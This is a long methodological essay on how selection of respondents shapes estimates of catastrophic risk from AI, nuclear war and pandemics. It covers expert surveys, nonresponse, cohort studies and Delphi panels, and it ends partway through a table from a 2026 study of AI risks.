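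Later surveys reached many more researchers. In one from 2017, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would have an extremely bad long-run effect, such as extinction. In fall 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. According to Field, roughly 40% of them put the chance of a catastrophic outcome from AI above 10%. They were much more worried than the superforecasters, whose estimate for extinction from AI was 0.38%, although catastrophe is a broader outcome than extinction and the respondents had again chosen to answer.

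*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* has the most recent figures for the community. In February 2026, 59 people who were about to attend a small summit on existential risk estimated the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The median was 25% and the mean 34%, and about three quarters answered 14% or more. If the published researchers' answers were spread about as widely as the leaders', the two groups' medians are about 1.4 log-odds units apart. This is close to the gap found more than a decade earlier between participants at AGI conferences and the most-cited authors.

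The two surveys, however, asked different questions at different times. The leaders considered extinction or disempowerment from any cause, while the published researchers considered only AI. One leader put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might still leave the future perfectly good. The surveys were also more than two years apart, a period of rapid progress in AI, and published researchers might well give higher figures today. The 1.4 units therefore include differences in wording and date as well as the difference between the groups.

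The summit's guest list wasn't a random sample of the safety community. A commenter on the results estimated that the invitees represent perhaps 30% of the thinking on AI safety and existential risk. The commenter also objected that the organizers had recommended several memos on one danger, then polled the readers and reported broad agreement that it deserved more effort. An organizer replied that attendees' votes had soon decided which memos stood out, and that many people had probably answered the poll before reading any memos. Another commenter thought the event should have included the sharpest critics from neighboring groups, such as MIRI and academic machine learning.

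titotal added that selection probably acts on forecast dates as well as on risk, because someone who expects AGI in a hundred years has little reason to make a career of AI safety. The middle half of the leaders' dates for an even chance of AGI ran only from 2031 to 2036. A commenter read the corresponding range for the 2023 survey of published researchers as running from about 2045 to some time after 2120, though for a more demanding milestone. A sharp cutoff on entry would produce such a narrow range, and so would a group of people who have read the same forecasts.

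### The same statements for academics, industry and safety researchers

Field's survey of 111 AI experts avoids the problem of unequal wording because everyone rated the same statements. The experts rated their agreement from 1 to 5 and did not give probabilities. About 66% of respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. The safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one seventh, so they probably come from only seven people. Most of the safety researchers came from one fellowship in Cambridge, England, which also funded the study. Field defined AGI as AI that does better scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

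| Statement | Safety | Academia | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always turn off AI systems that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AI | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

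Academics are less inclined than safety researchers to think that advanced systems will arrive soon, or that people would be unable to switch them off. The gap over switching them off is the widest in the table. There are only seven safety researchers, but chance is an unlikely explanation for this gap, which is about three standard errors if their answers vary as much as everyone else's. The groups hardly differ on whether such systems will develop drives of their own, the claim outsiders might expect to divide them.

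In the survey's randomized experiment, each respondent read one of four short texts and then rated the statements again. Three were warnings: an excerpt by Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook; an essay on dangerous technologies by the computer scientist Bill Joy; and a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, a magazine article about preventing the misuse of AI, mentioned neither AGI nor extinction and served as the baseline. Ratings moved slightly toward concern, but Field found no statistically significant effect and no clear difference between the texts.

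The experiment was too small to support Field's interpretation of the result as a sign of settled worldviews that resist new arguments. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text if the groups were equal. With groups of that size, a simple comparison of final ratings would detect a difference between two texts only if their readers ended up about 0.7 points apart. Safety researchers and academics differ by 1.7 points on whether people overstate catastrophic risks, so a five-minute text could have closed a third of that gap without such a comparison detecting it. Measuring each reader's change would be somewhat more sensitive.

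### Nuclear and biological risk

The XPT allows a comparison within a single panel, because the specialists in each risk answered the same questions as 15 general existential-risk experts, who study long-run threats to humanity as a whole. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?* gives the final medians for a nuclear catastrophe, in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years.

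| Group | Number | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear specialists | 13 | 1% | 3.4% | 8% |
| General existential-risk experts | 15 | 1% | 3.08% | 7.24% |
| Experts in other fields | 45 | 1.4% | 4% | 8% |
| Superforecasters | 88 | 0.5% | 1.83% | 4% |
| College graduates | 478 | 4% | 6% | 10% |

Existential-risk researchers were no more worried about nuclear war than nuclear specialists. The two groups' medians for 2100 differ by about 0.1 in log-odds, and both exceed the superforecasters' median by more than 0.6. The two groups also gave similar estimates for extinction from nuclear war. If existential-risk researchers exaggerated every danger, their estimates should have been higher than the specialists' here.

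But these nuclear specialists may not represent their profession. FRI recruited experts by writing to organizations that work on existential risk, as well as to university departments and laboratories, and by advertising on blogs and Twitter. Of the experts it chose, 44% had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working directly on such risks, compared with 11% of the superforecasters. The figures in the table also come from the end of the tournament, when experts from different fields had spent months on the same teams, so their solo forecasts would make a cleaner comparison.

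In the XPT, 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup. This difference is informative about how the panels were recruited, but it can't by itself explain the gap in their estimates. Suppose attendees gave higher estimates than non-attendees by a fixed amount in log-odds, and the two panels were otherwise alike. Because the attendance rates differ by 33 percentage points, a gap of two units between the panels' averages would require attendees' estimates to be about six units higher, or about 400 times the odds. Attendance is a crude marker, though, because many people in the risk-focused community may never have gone to a meetup. Comparing attendees with non-attendees within each panel would be a better test.

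*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* surveyed 110 specialists and comes closer to representing the nuclear profession as a whole, although its sample also depended on who agreed to take part. The specialists' median estimate of 5% isn't directly comparable with the XPT's figures, because it was for an event causing at least 10 million deaths and the XPT's outcome requires roughly 80 times as many.

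The 2008 Oxford conference offers a rough comparison. If the annual risk is constant, a 5% risk over the 21 years from 2024 to 2045 corresponds to about 20% over the 92 years that the conference considered. That 20%, which is for 10 million deaths, falls between the conference's medians of 30% for at least a million deaths and 10% for at least a billion. This comparison could reveal only a large disagreement, and the world changed between the two surveys, but it shows no sign that the risk-focused community was more worried about nuclear war than the nuclear profession was.

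At least one prominent existential-risk researcher is less worried about extinction from nuclear war than the nuclear specialists are. In Aird's (2020) public database of existential-risk estimates, Toby Ord gives nuclear war about a 0.1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2120. The XPT's nuclear specialists gave it a 0.55% chance of causing extinction by 2100. Ord's figure covers a broader outcome and a longer period, so it would be the higher of the two if he and the specialists agreed about the risk.

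The biological estimates in the database come from people who write about existential risk and from participants in the 2008 conference, not from surveys of microbiologists or public-health officials. Ord gives engineered pandemics about a 3% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2120, and the 2008 median for extinction by 2100 was 2%. A 2015 report by Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong put the chance that synthetic biology would end human life or permanently destroy civilization within a century at 0.0001%. Even within this group, the highest of these figures is 30,000 times the lowest, a far wider range than any gap between groups in the XPT. Differences in how the outcome is defined explain little of this range, since Pamlin and Armstrong's outcome includes more than extinction.

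A proper comparison therefore needs a random sample of the risk-focused community as well as of the field. Otherwise the result depends on whose estimates the researcher quotes, and the most quoted estimates are not a random sample. Aird also warns that many of the estimators had probably seen one another's figures. Even people who study these risks don't reliably answer surveys about them. David Denkenberger, who works on feeding people after global disasters, sent questions to 31 researchers of global catastrophes for a model of the harm from nuclear war. He got seven replies, including his own.

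### People who do not answer

Choosing names at random helps little if few of the people chosen reply. Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues studied 18 possible harms from AI in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024). They emailed 8,000 authors from the top three machine-learning conferences and offered each a $50 gift card for ten minutes of work, but only 120 (1.5%) agreed to take part.

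The experts who did take part rated the harms as less likely and less severe than 400 registered US voters did. The voters also thought existential risks were more likely. A field can therefore be less worried than the public even though its safety specialists are more worried than the field as a whole. Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that the voters may be alarmist or the experts complacent, since experts have an incentive to play down risks that their own work may cause. Their data cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

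A low response rate leaves a group's views uncertain even when most respondents agree. In Field's survey, 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but about 90% of the people on the mailing list never replied. The true share on the list could range from about 8%, if all the nonrespondents would have disagreed, to about 98%, if all would have agreed. Neither extreme is plausible, but narrowing the range requires either an assumption about the nonrespondents or answers from some of them.

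Müller and Bostrom worried that people who thought human-level AI unlikely, or the whole idea confused, would ignore their questionnaire. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher known for his criticism of AI and a keynote speaker at their 2011 conference, had told them, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." So they picked 28 non-respondents at random, 11 from that conference and 17 from the most-cited authors, and pressed each of them by personal email to answer, which three did.

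The two new respondents from the most-cited group gave, on average, 2025 as the year by which human-level AI would be as likely as not, well before their group's median of 2050. The one additional conference attendee chose a date later than the attendees' median but earlier than their mean. Müller and Bostrom found no support for the idea that non-respondents expected AI later, but conceded that three people are too few for a confident judgment. They compared only the dates, so the follow-up did not measure how likely the non-respondents thought a catastrophe was.

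The method was better than its result. Because the 17 authors were a random draw from the non-respondents, their answers can stand in for the whole silent group if nearly all of them reply. The estimate for the full list is then the average among respondents, weighted by the share who responded, plus the average from the follow-up, weighted by the share who did not. Among the most-cited authors, the 29% who responded gave a mean date of 2072. Letting the two late replies stand for the other 71% gives

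0.29 × 2072 + 0.71 × 2025 ≈ 2039.

Two people would thus move the whole group's mean by 33 years. The new date is unreliable, since 15 of the 17 still did not answer and the two who agreed after a personal request may differ from those who held out. But the size of the shift shows that the result depends more on the non-respondents' opinions than on the respondents' answers. A researcher with a fixed budget would probably learn more from pursuing 50 randomly chosen non-respondents by telephone, with substantial payment, than from sending thousands more emails.

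### Whether a random member of the field knows enough

Many people in the risk-focused community would object that even a survey answered by the whole field would have little value, because a typical machine-learning researcher has spent years on a narrow technical problem and perhaps only a few hours on human extinction. Field quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who argues that expertise in one branch of AI does not make someone an expert in AI safety, just as a software developer is not necessarily a cybersecurity expert. On this view, averaging the whole field's estimates mixes a few informed ones with many guesses, which may depend heavily on the format of the question.

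Some respondents' limited knowledge is a reasonable objection to treating the wider field's average as the truth, but not to sampling the field, because researchers can measure how much each person knows and see whether the estimates change with it. Field's survey took a first step by asking respondents to rate their familiarity with four ideas from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning. A third had at most heard of the alignment problem, the challenge of making AI systems reliably pursue human interests, and 58% had at most heard of scalable oversight, the study of how people could supervise systems more capable than themselves. The safety researchers, in turn, were somewhat less familiar than the others with the harder machine-learning concepts.

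Among respondents who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Across the whole sample, though, familiarity explains little of the disagreement. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23, so familiarity with the idea accounts for about 5% of the variation in the answers. Self-ratings are an imprecise measure of knowledge, and a better one might show a stronger link, but this correlation is much too weak to support attributing most of the field's skepticism to ignorance.

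A short test would measure knowledge better than self-ratings do. It could ask respondents to state the main arguments for and against a risk, and include an invented term to catch people who claim to know everything. The most useful group would then be people in the wider field who pass the test but never joined the community. Knowledge becomes a more likely explanation for the gap if their estimates match the community's, and selection becomes more likely if their estimates resemble those of less informed colleagues. The inference is imperfect, since these people may have stayed out because the arguments did not convince them, which would bias the group's estimates downward.

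## Recording estimates before people join a risk community

In every comparison so far, researchers questioned people who had already chosen their field and colleagues, so the effects of selection and learning are hard to tell apart. In a cohort study, researchers would start earlier, asking a large group of students or early-career scientists for their probability of a defined catastrophe. They would store the dated answers and repeat the question every year or two. Some of the group would later work on preventing catastrophes, and most would not. The researchers would have to define in advance what counts as joining a risk community, so that they could not later pick the definition that gave the result they liked.

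### A worked example

The table uses invented numbers for the two groups' typical estimates.

| | First survey | Final survey | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who later join | 12% | 20% | +8 points |
| People who never join | 2% | 3% | +1 point |
| Gap | 10 points | 17 points | +7 points |

With only a survey at the end, researchers would find the gap of 17 percentage points between joiners and people who never joined, but could not tell how much of it existed before anyone joined. The first survey shows that 10 of those points did, and that the other 7 arose afterwards. Joiners' estimates rose by 8 points, but the estimates of people who never joined also rose by 1, perhaps because of the news, so the joiners' extra rise is 7 points.

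The share of the final gap that existed before joining depends on the scale. It was 59% in percentage points and 91% in log-odds, where the gap was 1.90 at the start and 2.09 at the end. The log-odds share is higher because the odds rose by about half among people who never joined and by 83% among joiners, which is a much smaller difference than that between their rises of one and eight percentage points. Log-odds are the better choice if the same piece of news would multiply everyone's odds by about the same factor. The researchers should choose the scale before they see the answers.

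The gap at entry can reflect earlier learning as well as temperament. A student might read a book about AI at 18, raise her estimate from 2% to 12%, and join a safety group at 21. If she were first surveyed at 20, her starting estimate would already include that increase. Researchers should therefore ask the first question as early as possible. Several rounds before anyone joins would show whether the future joiners' estimates were already rising. If they were, some of the seven points would probably have appeared without joining, because subtracting the other group's change isolates the effect of joining only if both groups' estimates would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

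### Learning and social pressure after joining

The seven points could come from the arguments new members hear, from colleagues or an employer who would find a low estimate odd, or from both. Researchers could ask a random half of the members for signed estimates and the other half for anonymous ones, to see whether some people say 20% but privately think 12%. The comparison would miss anyone who had come to believe the group's number.

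A course with more qualified applicants than places allows a better test. Suppose the organizers hold a lottery for the places and survey every applicant a year later, whether or not they attended. The winners and losers were alike on average before the draw, so a later difference between them comes from the offer of a place. Not everyone will comply with the draw. If 80% of the winners attend, 10% of the losers find a similar course elsewhere, and the winners' estimates are on average 2.1 points higher than the losers' (again, invented numbers), then attending raised estimates by 2.1/(0.8 − 0.1), or 3 points, among the people whose attendance the lottery decided.

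This would still combine the effects of learning and social pressure. To separate them, the organizers could assign applicants by lottery to one of two versions of the course, one with only solitary reading and one that adds weekly discussions. If only the second version raised estimates, the meetings would matter more than the reading, though people also learn from good discussion. A lottery also measures a course's effect only on people who applied for it, and a few weeks of classes are a small part of joining a community.

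### The Harvard event

A search of fellowship entry surveys, panel surveys of effective altruists and course evaluations found no completed study that recorded catastrophe estimates before people joined and then followed both joiners and non-joiners. Some groups may hold useful unpublished data. In a comment on *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, one organizer offered to share data on attitudes before and after two Alignment Jams, hackathons on AI safety.

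*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) is the nearest published substitute, but it covers views over only about an hour. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience at a book talk at Harvard University in March 2026. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience had 13 minutes for questions.

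About 180 people attended. Of these, 129 answered an anonymous survey beforehand, 113 answered one afterwards, and 89 could be matched across the two. Respondents chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", assuming that companies developed it largely unimpeded. Kestin and Soares calculated averages from the midpoints of the ranges.

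The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median moved from the 40–60% range to the next range up, which the abstract reports as a rise from 50% to 70%. That makes the change look larger than it was, because 54 of the 89 people did not change their answer. Of the rest, 29 raised their answer and 6 lowered it.

| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Went up | Went down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
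| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Learning from unfamiliar arguments would produce this pattern, but so would social pressure, since people who know little about a subject hold their opinions loosely. The reversal among experts is weak evidence because it comes from two people. The survey also asked about familiarity only after the event. People shaken by the talk might well conclude that they had known little about the subject before, and enough such answers would create the trend by themselves.

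Kestin and Soares take the growth in confidence as a sign that people really updated their beliefs, because those who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident in them. But hearing a confident speaker among a sympathetic audience could raise both estimates and confidence. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that attendees may have felt pressure to give higher answers, and that anonymity reduces this pressure without removing it.

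The audience's estimates before the event are more informative about selection than the change afterwards. When AI researchers answered a similar question in 2023, their mean was 16.2% and their median 5%. The Harvard audience was already 34 points above the researchers' mean before Soares began, and the event added 6. Kestin and Soares say that self-selection probably explains part of the difference, since people chose to attend a talk with a provocative title. As other possible explanations, they list the assumption of unimpeded development, the fixed ranges and the two years of AI progress between the surveys. Selection can't explain all 34 points, but differences in wording and date would have to explain more than 28 of them for the event's effect to be larger than selection's.

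Before the talk, attendees who knew the arguments well were about as worried as those who knew little. Reading about AI risk could still raise people's estimates, but an audience is a poor sample for detecting that effect. People who know little about AI risk probably come only if it already worries them, while those who know a lot may come out of professional interest. This would hide a link between knowledge and worry that exists in the wider population.

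The event had no comparison group, and nobody asked the audience again a month later. The rise in estimates doesn't conflict with Field's small randomized experiment with short readings, which found no significant effect.

### Panels of people who had already joined

Most studies that follow people for longer started after those people had joined a risk community. Hurford and Barnett (2017), in *Have EA priorities changed over time*, matched 184 people who answered surveys of the effective altruism movement in both 2015 and 2017. Between the two surveys, 36 of them came to rate AI as a top or near-top cause and 7 stopped doing so. A split this uneven would very rarely arise by chance. It shows that members of such a movement do change their minds after joining, mostly toward giving AI higher priority.

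It does not show that the movement changed them. AI was in the news between 2015 and 2017, and there was no comparison group of similar outsiders to show how much the news mattered. People who lost interest and left the movement were also unlikely to fill in its 2017 survey. A cause can also move up someone's list because it seems neglected or easier to work on, even if their estimate of the danger stays the same.

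Hurford and Barnett also compared veterans with newcomers as a substitute for following individuals over time. The comparison could not measure how anyone had changed, because the recruits of different years seem to have differed from the start. In the 2017 survey, newcomers favored global poverty more than veterans did, which would suggest that people gradually move away from it, but in the 2015 survey newcomers had favored it less. Similarly, when climate change overtook AI in the movement's 2019 survey, Rethink Priorities had no panel and could not tell in *EAS2019 cause prioritization* whether veterans had changed their preferences or the survey had reached a different mix of people.

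Surveys of AI researchers raise a similar question. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* reports that, in a 2022 survey, researchers with at most five years of experience saw greater risks from advanced AI than more senior researchers did. Researchers may become less worried as they gain experience, or the most worried may leave ordinary AI work within a few years. Surveying the same junior researchers over time, including those who leave, would show which explanation is right.

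A small panel does exist for the wider field. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) covers machine-learning researchers who answered surveys in both 2016 and 2019. The 49 who forecast the arrival of human-level AI both times did not significantly change their dates. They roughly correspond to the people in the invented example who never join, but they forecast when AI would arrive rather than how dangerous it would be, and the paper describes the panel as too small to test individual change well.

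### Studies with a comparison group

*Case control survey of EAGx attendees* reports a survey by the organizers of a 2023 effective altruism conference in Melbourne. They asked 65 attendees and 69 non-attendees to rate the priority of several causes from 0 to 4. Most of the non-attendees came from the conference's mailing list and Facebook groups. Six months later, 38 attendees and 40 non-attendees answered again. Their ratings for AI risk, biosecurity and nuclear security had not changed significantly in either group.

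The two groups differed a good deal at the start. For example, attendees had an average of 12.9 friends in the movement, and the others had 4.9. The comparison of changes allows groups to start at different levels, so these differences don't rule it out, although one reader argued that they did. They do make it less likely that the groups would have changed in parallel without the conference.

The study's size is a worse problem. Another commenter calculated that it had only a 23% chance of detecting an average difference of 0.2 points on such scales, and that it would need about 200 people in each group for an 80% chance. With the same dropout rate, each group would have to start with about 345 people. The conference had accepted only about 300, so this one event would have been too small even if everyone had replied.

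One reader suggested a lottery in which the conference would accept 30 more people than it could hold and then exclude 30 at random, but worried that this might remove speakers and volunteers and hurt the people turned away. A member of the study team thought excluding highly qualified people would be too great a loss. He preferred to compare attendees with people who had been accepted but couldn't come, pooled over several years of conferences. Reasons for not coming, such as illness and work schedules, are less random than a lottery but probably have little to do with someone's views on extinction.

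Leaf, a British organization that runs courses for talented teenagers on how to do good, came closer to a random offer. According to *Lessons from two years of talent search pilots*, 755 people applied for its residential program in 2023. Three months later, Leaf compared those it had accepted with those it had narrowly rejected, and adjusted for the remaining differences. Applicants just above and below a cutoff should be similar, so this design removes much of the selection effect. Leaf's director called the results disappointing, with some positive changes but fewer than the cost would justify, and published no figures. By contrast, most participants in Leaf's later online courses said their views on the world's most important problems had changed. People may therefore report more change than a comparison with similar applicants would find, although the two programs differed.

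### Memory, dropout and numbers

Asking current members what they used to believe would be much easier than recording their estimates before they join. The organizer who offered the Alignment Jam data also had a survey of 70 people about, in effect, what converted them. But people reconstruct old opinions from present ones, and a dated estimate avoids this problem. In the invented example, joiners who remembered their original 12% as 5% would report a rise of 15 points instead of 8, and those who remembered it as 18% would report a rise of only 2.

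Dropout can make the average estimate seem to rise when it hasn't. Suppose all joiners start at 12%, and after some years in the community half have gone up to 20% and half have gone down to 4%. Their average is still 12%. If those who went down to 4% leave and stop answering, the average among the remaining members will be 20%, and it will look as if being in the community raised their estimates by 8 percentage points. Researchers therefore need to keep following people who leave, and to count them as joiners. Equal dropout in the two groups, such as the 42% in the Melbourne study, is reassuring only if the same kinds of people dropped out of each.

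Few students join a risk-focused community, so a study must start with a very large sample. In the invented example, suppose that estimates within each group have a standard deviation of 1.5 in log-odds and that individual changes have a standard deviation of 1. A study then needs fewer than ten joiners for an 80% chance of detecting the gap at entry, which is 1.90 units. The extra rise after entry is only 0.19 units, so the same chance of detecting it requires about 217 joiners who stay to the end. If 1% of students join and 42% of those joiners drop out of the study, the researchers must start with about 37,000 students.

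Recruiting from introductory courses on catastrophic risk would reduce the number of people needed. If 20% of the people on such a course went on to join, about 1,900 would be enough. But they would have already chosen to take the course, so part of the selection would have happened before the first survey, and researchers would underestimate the gap at entry. A better way to save effort is to ask every new student at several large universities one question, then later follow all those who join but only a random thousand or so of the others. Even if the follow-up failed, researchers could measure the gap at entry by matching the stored answers to people who later joined, provided the students had agreed to this at the start.

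## The Delphi method and blind aggregation

In a Delphi study, a panel of experts answers the same questions several times without meeting. After each round, the organizers send everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and the reasons for them, and the experts can revise their estimates. Olaf Helmer and Norman Dalkey developed the method at the RAND Corporation. A Delphi study takes months rather than the years needed to follow students into a risk community. But it mainly corrects for panelists' influence on one another rather than for estimator selection, which happens earlier, when people choose a field and organizers choose a panel.

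### From invitation to final median

The organizers first define who counts as an expert and invite people who fit. Each expert then answers alone, so the first round has all the selection effects of an ordinary survey. Next, the organizers report the median and the interquartile range, which contains the middle half of the answers. Helmer-Hirschberg (1967), in *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions*, describes a sequence of four questionnaires in which the organizers invite anyone outside that range to defend or reconsider their estimate. The other panelists read these defenses and answer again.

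A Delphi study ends after a fixed number of rounds or when the answers stop changing. Fixing the number in advance is safer, because organizers who continue until the panel agrees will tend to report agreement whatever the evidence. The result is the median and spread of the last round's answers. RAND's researchers did not expect unanimity. In a few studies the answers clustered around two values, and in such cases the median can be a number that almost no panelist believes.

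Anonymity removes the effects of rank, reputation and forceful speakers. A junior analyst can contradict a famous professor without knowing it, and the professor can change an answer without losing face. Anonymity does not affect who is invited, who accepts or who stays to the end. The organizers also keep considerable power because they write the questions and summarize the panelists' reasons. Beard and colleagues warn that some panelists may shift their answers toward the group's to preserve consensus. They also doubt that anonymity can make experts' judgments independent in a close-knit field, where people may already know one another's opinions.

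### RAND's first panels

In an early experiment, Dalkey and Helmer asked seven experts how many atomic bombs an enemy would need to cripple US munitions production. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, the first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 and the last from 167 to 360, so the ratio of highest to lowest fell from 100 to about 2. The experiment showed that the procedure could bring experts' answers close together, but not whether the answers had become more accurate, because the right number is unknown.

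Gordon and Helmer (1964), in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, used the Delphi method to forecast up to fifty years ahead. They sent four questionnaires, about two months apart, to each of six panels, which covered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, war prevention and weapons. The median respondent put the chance of another major war at 10% within ten years and 25% within twenty-five, and the panel thought escalation the most likely cause. Both figures are consistent with a constant risk of a little over 1% a year.

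No world war had broken out by 1989, but that is weak evidence about the forecast's accuracy. If the true chance of war was 25%, peace was still three times as likely.

About 150 people received an invitation to the study, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Of these, 35 belonged to RAND and 7 were RAND consultants, so about half the respondents had ties to an institute where planning for nuclear war was a large part of the work. Each panel returned an average of between 14 and 15 questionnaires per round. The war forecast therefore reflects the opinions of a small group with unusual exposure to the subject. They may have overestimated the danger because they thought about it every day, or underestimated it because they had faith in deterrence, and three more rounds with the same people could not show which.

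The study also shows how answers can converge for reasons unrelated to learning. In the second round, the panel on scientific breakthroughs estimated the year by which "chemical control over heredity" would be as likely as not. The median answer was 1993, and the middle half of the answers ran from 1982 to 2033. In the third round the median was 2000 and the middle half ran from 1989 to 2015, a range about half as wide. But between the rounds Gordon and Helmer had reworded the item to ask about controlling hereditary defects by molecular engineering, a narrower achievement, and some of the people answering had changed. Gordon and Helmer could only guess why the range had narrowed.

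### Tests on questions with known answers

Several RAND experiments used questions whose answers the researchers could look up. Dalkey's *Experiments in Group Prediction* reports that the spread of answers shrinks mostly between the first and second rounds, and that accuracy, where it could be checked, improves over the rounds. In other RAND experiments, more often than not, face-to-face discussion made group estimates less accurate and anonymous feedback made them more accurate. This is reasonable evidence that Delphi produces more accurate estimates than a meeting, at least for questions of fact.

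How much people changed their answers in those experiments depended on how far their first answer was from the group's median and from the truth. This is probably because people who know an answer keep it while people who are guessing move toward the group, which shifts the median toward those who know. Nobody knows the probability of human extinction the way someone can know the length of a river, so the people who refuse to move on that question may simply be the most confident, and confidence can come from temperament or from membership in a group that shares the view.

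Dalkey and Brown (1971), in *Comparison of Group Judgment Techniques with Short-Range Predictions and Almanac Questions*, came closer to forecasting. Eight groups of about 20 students and graduates answered 40 questions about the near future in two rounds, and 32 of the questions had usable outcomes. The spread of a group's answers was more strongly linked to its accuracy for these predictions than for almanac questions. Disagreement is therefore a useful warning sign when people answer independently. Agreement produced by feedback is not necessarily a good sign, because feedback can reduce the spread without improving accuracy.

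Harold Sackman's *Delphi Critique*, a book from the 1970s, criticized both the method and the way researchers used it. Sackman complained that panelists gave snap judgments on complex issues, that vague questions produced ambiguous results, and that what organizers called consensus was group suggestion. He also found considerable evidence that panels of experts and of laypeople often gave indistinguishable answers. If that holds for catastrophes, recruiting specialists adds little knowledge to a panel but still adds whatever selection effect the specialists bring. Sackman did not systematically compare Delphi with the alternatives, so the method could have all these faults and still be better than a single survey or a committee.

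### Agreement on a biased panel

A narrow spread of estimates is poor evidence that they are accurate. In the invented field described earlier, estimates center on 1%. A panel recruited only from the most worried 16% of that field would give estimates averaging about 9%, with a band of one standard deviation either side running from about 5% to 16%. If every panelist moved halfway toward the group's average in log-odds after each summary, two summaries would narrow the band to about 8% to 11%, but the average would still be about 9%.

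The panel now looks almost unanimous, but its central estimate is still 9%. A panel recruited from the least worried 16% would converge in the same way on 0.1%. Each panel could reasonably conclude from its own narrow spread that the matter was nearly settled. The disagreement would show only if the two panels were compared, so a Delphi study of a contested risk should either recruit from both camps or run a separate panel for each.

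The rule that people outside the interquartile range must explain their estimates adds to the problem. About half the panel falls outside that range by definition, and the easiest way for any of them to avoid writing an explanation is to move their estimate inside it. A dissenter on a biased panel therefore has to do more work than someone in the majority, even if most people in the wider field share the dissenter's view. Asking everyone for reasons would remove this difference.

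The first round is the best record of what the panelists believed before they influenced one another. Organizers should therefore publish the first-round answers alongside the final ones, and show how panelists who dropped out had answered.

### Discussion between two private rounds

The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate and Aggregate) is a newer method related to Delphi that existential-risk researchers helped to develop. Participants study the question, give a private first estimate, and discuss their differences openly. They then give a second private estimate, and the organizers combine these second estimates. Beard and colleagues point out that IDEA drops Delphi's aim of consensus and lets participants question one another directly, whereas Delphi panelists can only respond to anonymous statements.

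Direct discussion can reveal within minutes that two people mean different things by "catastrophe", which several rounds of questionnaires might never reveal. It also brings back some of the social pressure that Delphi was meant to remove, and RAND's experiments give reason to worry about that. The private final vote partly protects against this pressure, because a person who went quiet in front of a forceful colleague can still record a different number. Beard and colleagues note that discussion can also push people further apart when they come to identify with opposing political or disciplinary positions.

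The XPT also used repeated rounds with feedback, but its superforecasters' and experts' estimates stayed far apart, which shows that this process doesn't always produce agreement. Dalkey and Helmer's seven experts could break their question down into factories, blast damage and repair times. The XPT's participants, by contrast, came from two groups with different backgrounds and disagreed about how an unprecedented technology would behave.

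### The 2026 study of AI risks

The largest recent application of the Delphi method to catastrophe is Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The panel had 272 members from 37 countries, each with at least two years of relevant work or three substantial publications on AI governance and risk. The organizers recruited them through invitations from a database, nominations by other participants, a public self-nomination form, and professional networks. They could track replies for the first two channels, where 163 of 826 invited people completed the survey. Up to 109 of the panelists, or 40%, came through the public form or the networks.

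The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people finished all of them. Before revising their answers, panelists saw histograms of everyone's answers, an AI-generated summary of the comments, and the comments without names. The study covered 24 kinds of risk, from biased decisions to weapons, and panelists estimated severity only for the kinds they knew about. For each of these, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm by 2030. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy or privacy.

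The table gives the panel's average probability of catastrophic harm under two scenarios for the five risks with the highest average severity. In the first scenario, organizations and governments add no new safeguards against AI risks. In the second, they add pragmatic and cost-effective ones.

| Risk | Panelists with expertise | No new safeguards (95% interval) | Pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
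| AI with dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Centralization of power | 80 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics (an AI race) | 68 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| False or misleading information | 71 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | at least 5% |

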